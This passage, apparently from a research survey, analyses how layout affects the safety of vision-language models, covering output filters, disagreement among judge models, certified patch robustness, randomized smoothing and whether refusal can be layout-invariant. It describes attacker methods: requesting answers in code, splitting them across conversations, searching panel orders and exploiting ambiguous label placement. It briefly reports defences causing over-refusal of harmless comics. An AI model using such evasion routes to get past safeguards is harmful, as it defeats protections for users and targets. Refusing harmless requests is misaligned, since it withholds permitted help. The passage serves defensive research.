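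An output filter reduces the effect of layout without making the underlying model consistent. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in one layout and 40% in another, and a filter catches 95% of harmful answers in both. The rates fall to 0.5% and 2%. The second layout is still four times as risky, but the difference has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 1.5.

Defences can have little effect on ordinary users. When Gou and colleagues replaced ECSO's last two steps with a flat refusal, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMBench, a general test, fell only from 64.18 to 63.83. Sensitive requests are harder to handle, and self-reflection made some models refuse many more of the harmless comics.

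It isn't always clear which answers a filter should block. Zhang, Guan and colleagues had four models judge the same responses to requests disguised as code, and the attack success rates based on each model's verdicts differed by a factor of two to four. The verdicts differed mainly on incomplete code. A strict filter would block harmless programming help more often, while a lenient one would let through fragments that an attacker could finish.

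Some answers make sense only with the image. If a user shows four bottles and asks which would be most dangerous to drink, the answer might be "the third one". A text-only output filter can't judge that answer, and a filter that also sees the image has to interpret the layout. An attacker who knows about the filter can also ask for the answer in code, or collect it in harmless-looking pieces over several conversations. For agents, the output may be only a click, so limits on their permissions are more useful than a text filter.

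### What a certificate for small patches guarantees

All these results come from particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker might do better. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) points out that stronger attacks had already broken several defences that looked good in tests. Certified robustness avoids this problem by proving that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's prediction.

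*PatchCleanser* (2021) proves this for image classifiers when an attacker can change one small square anywhere in the image. The classifier is run on many copies of the image, each with a different region covered. The regions are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one hides the attacker's square completely.

Suppose that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of covers. If all the copies with one cover get the same label, that label must be right, because one of the covers hides the attacker's square. If the labels differ, the software adds a second cover to each copy whose label differs from the majority. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains why this works. If the first cover hides the square, the label stays right under every second cover. If the first cover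 misses the square, one of the second covers will hide it and produce the right label, so a wrong label will change under at least one second cover. The software therefore accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second cover, and otherwise keeps the majority label.

The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. *PatchCleanser* reports results for squares covering 2% of the image. In a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image, such a square is about 141 pixels wide, enough for a short written instruction. The certificate holds for any content inside the square, so for a classifier it would cover such an instruction.

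The certificate wouldn't cover a sign that extends beyond the square, or a rearranged page, where pixels change all over the image and no single cover can hide them all. It also applies only to a single label, while a vision-language model can word an answer in many ways. Finally, it guarantees the same result as for a clean image, but in a jailbreak the written instruction is the request itself, so there is no clean version of the image to match.

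Other certificates allow changes across the whole image, provided that they are small. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends one such method from classifiers to models that generate text. In the standard version for classifiers, software adds random noise to many copies and takes the most common decision. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the decision has probability p > 0.5, it can't change within a distance of

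R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. On a greyscale page where black is 0 and white is 1, moving a letter made of 50 black pixels to an empty spot changes 100 pixels by 1 each, a distance of √100 = 10. Moving one letter therefore goes far beyond the guarantee.

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, come closer to what a guarantee for layout would require. They certify predictions against changes in shape, size and style, using text descriptions to define each change. But panel order is harder than size to describe as a gradual change, and certifying a model's prediction about an object doesn't show that its decision to refuse is stable.

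### Whether meaning makes invariance impossible

There is a simple argument that no model can be both safe and fully invariant to layout. Suppose an image shows the words "me" and "my ex" with an arrow between them labelled "tracks phone", and the user types "What should I do next?" If the arrow runs from "my ex" to "me", the user probably needs protection. If the labels change places, the user seems to want help with stalking. A model that ignored the arrangement would make the same decision both times, so it would either refuse to help a victim or help a stalker.

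The argument is sound, but it rules out only invariance to every rearrangement. Layout-invariant safety requires a model to treat layouts alike only when they express the same request, and these two images express different requests. The model could refuse the second request whether it appeared as a diagram, a row of panels or a sentence, and help with the first in all of those forms.

The strongest case that this narrower goal is possible is that a process with two steps would achieve it. Let C turn every layout of a request into the same text, including any relations that matter, such as who is tracking whom. Let g decide from that text alone whether to refuse. Then

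R(r, ℓ) = g(C(r, ℓ))

is the same for every layout ℓ in the set. Nothing in this depends on ignoring meaning. The remaining problem is accuracy. If C gets each of ten layouts right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right for 81.7% of requests (0.98¹⁰). For the other 18.3%, the decisions could differ, although many transcription errors wouldn't affect the decision.

Some evidence suggests that current models' safety is already partly layout-invariant. The ten open models that Li and colleagues tested refused requests written in images almost as often as typed ones. In the tests by Song and colleagues, transcribing the text first lowered attack success on degraded images to about the level for clear ones. Both results concern single blocks of text, which are much easier to transcribe than diagrams or comics.

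The strongest argument against layout-invariant safety being possible is that an attacker needs only one layout that works. Nine panels can be arranged in 362,880 orders (9!), even without changes to size, font or spacing. Suppose order doesn't affect the meaning and a developer tests 1,000 random orders without a failure. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would leave around 1,090 orders that work for the attacker. An attacker who searches for them is more likely to find one than someone who picks orders at random.

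The edge of the set is also unclear. If the label "my ex" moves a few pixels at a time from one end of the arrow to the other, while "me" moves the opposite way, a model that helps at the start and refuses at the end must change its decision somewhere. If people can't tell what the image means during some stretch in the middle, the model can change its decision there without treating two clear versions of the same request differently. But people won't all agree on where that stretch begins, and an attacker can choose a layout that falls within it.

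These objections rule out a guarantee from testing alone, but they don't rule out making the differences between layouts very small. If an image is unclear, the model could also ask what the user means before deciding. The user might lie, but the model would then be judging a typed statement, which moving the labels again wouldn't change.
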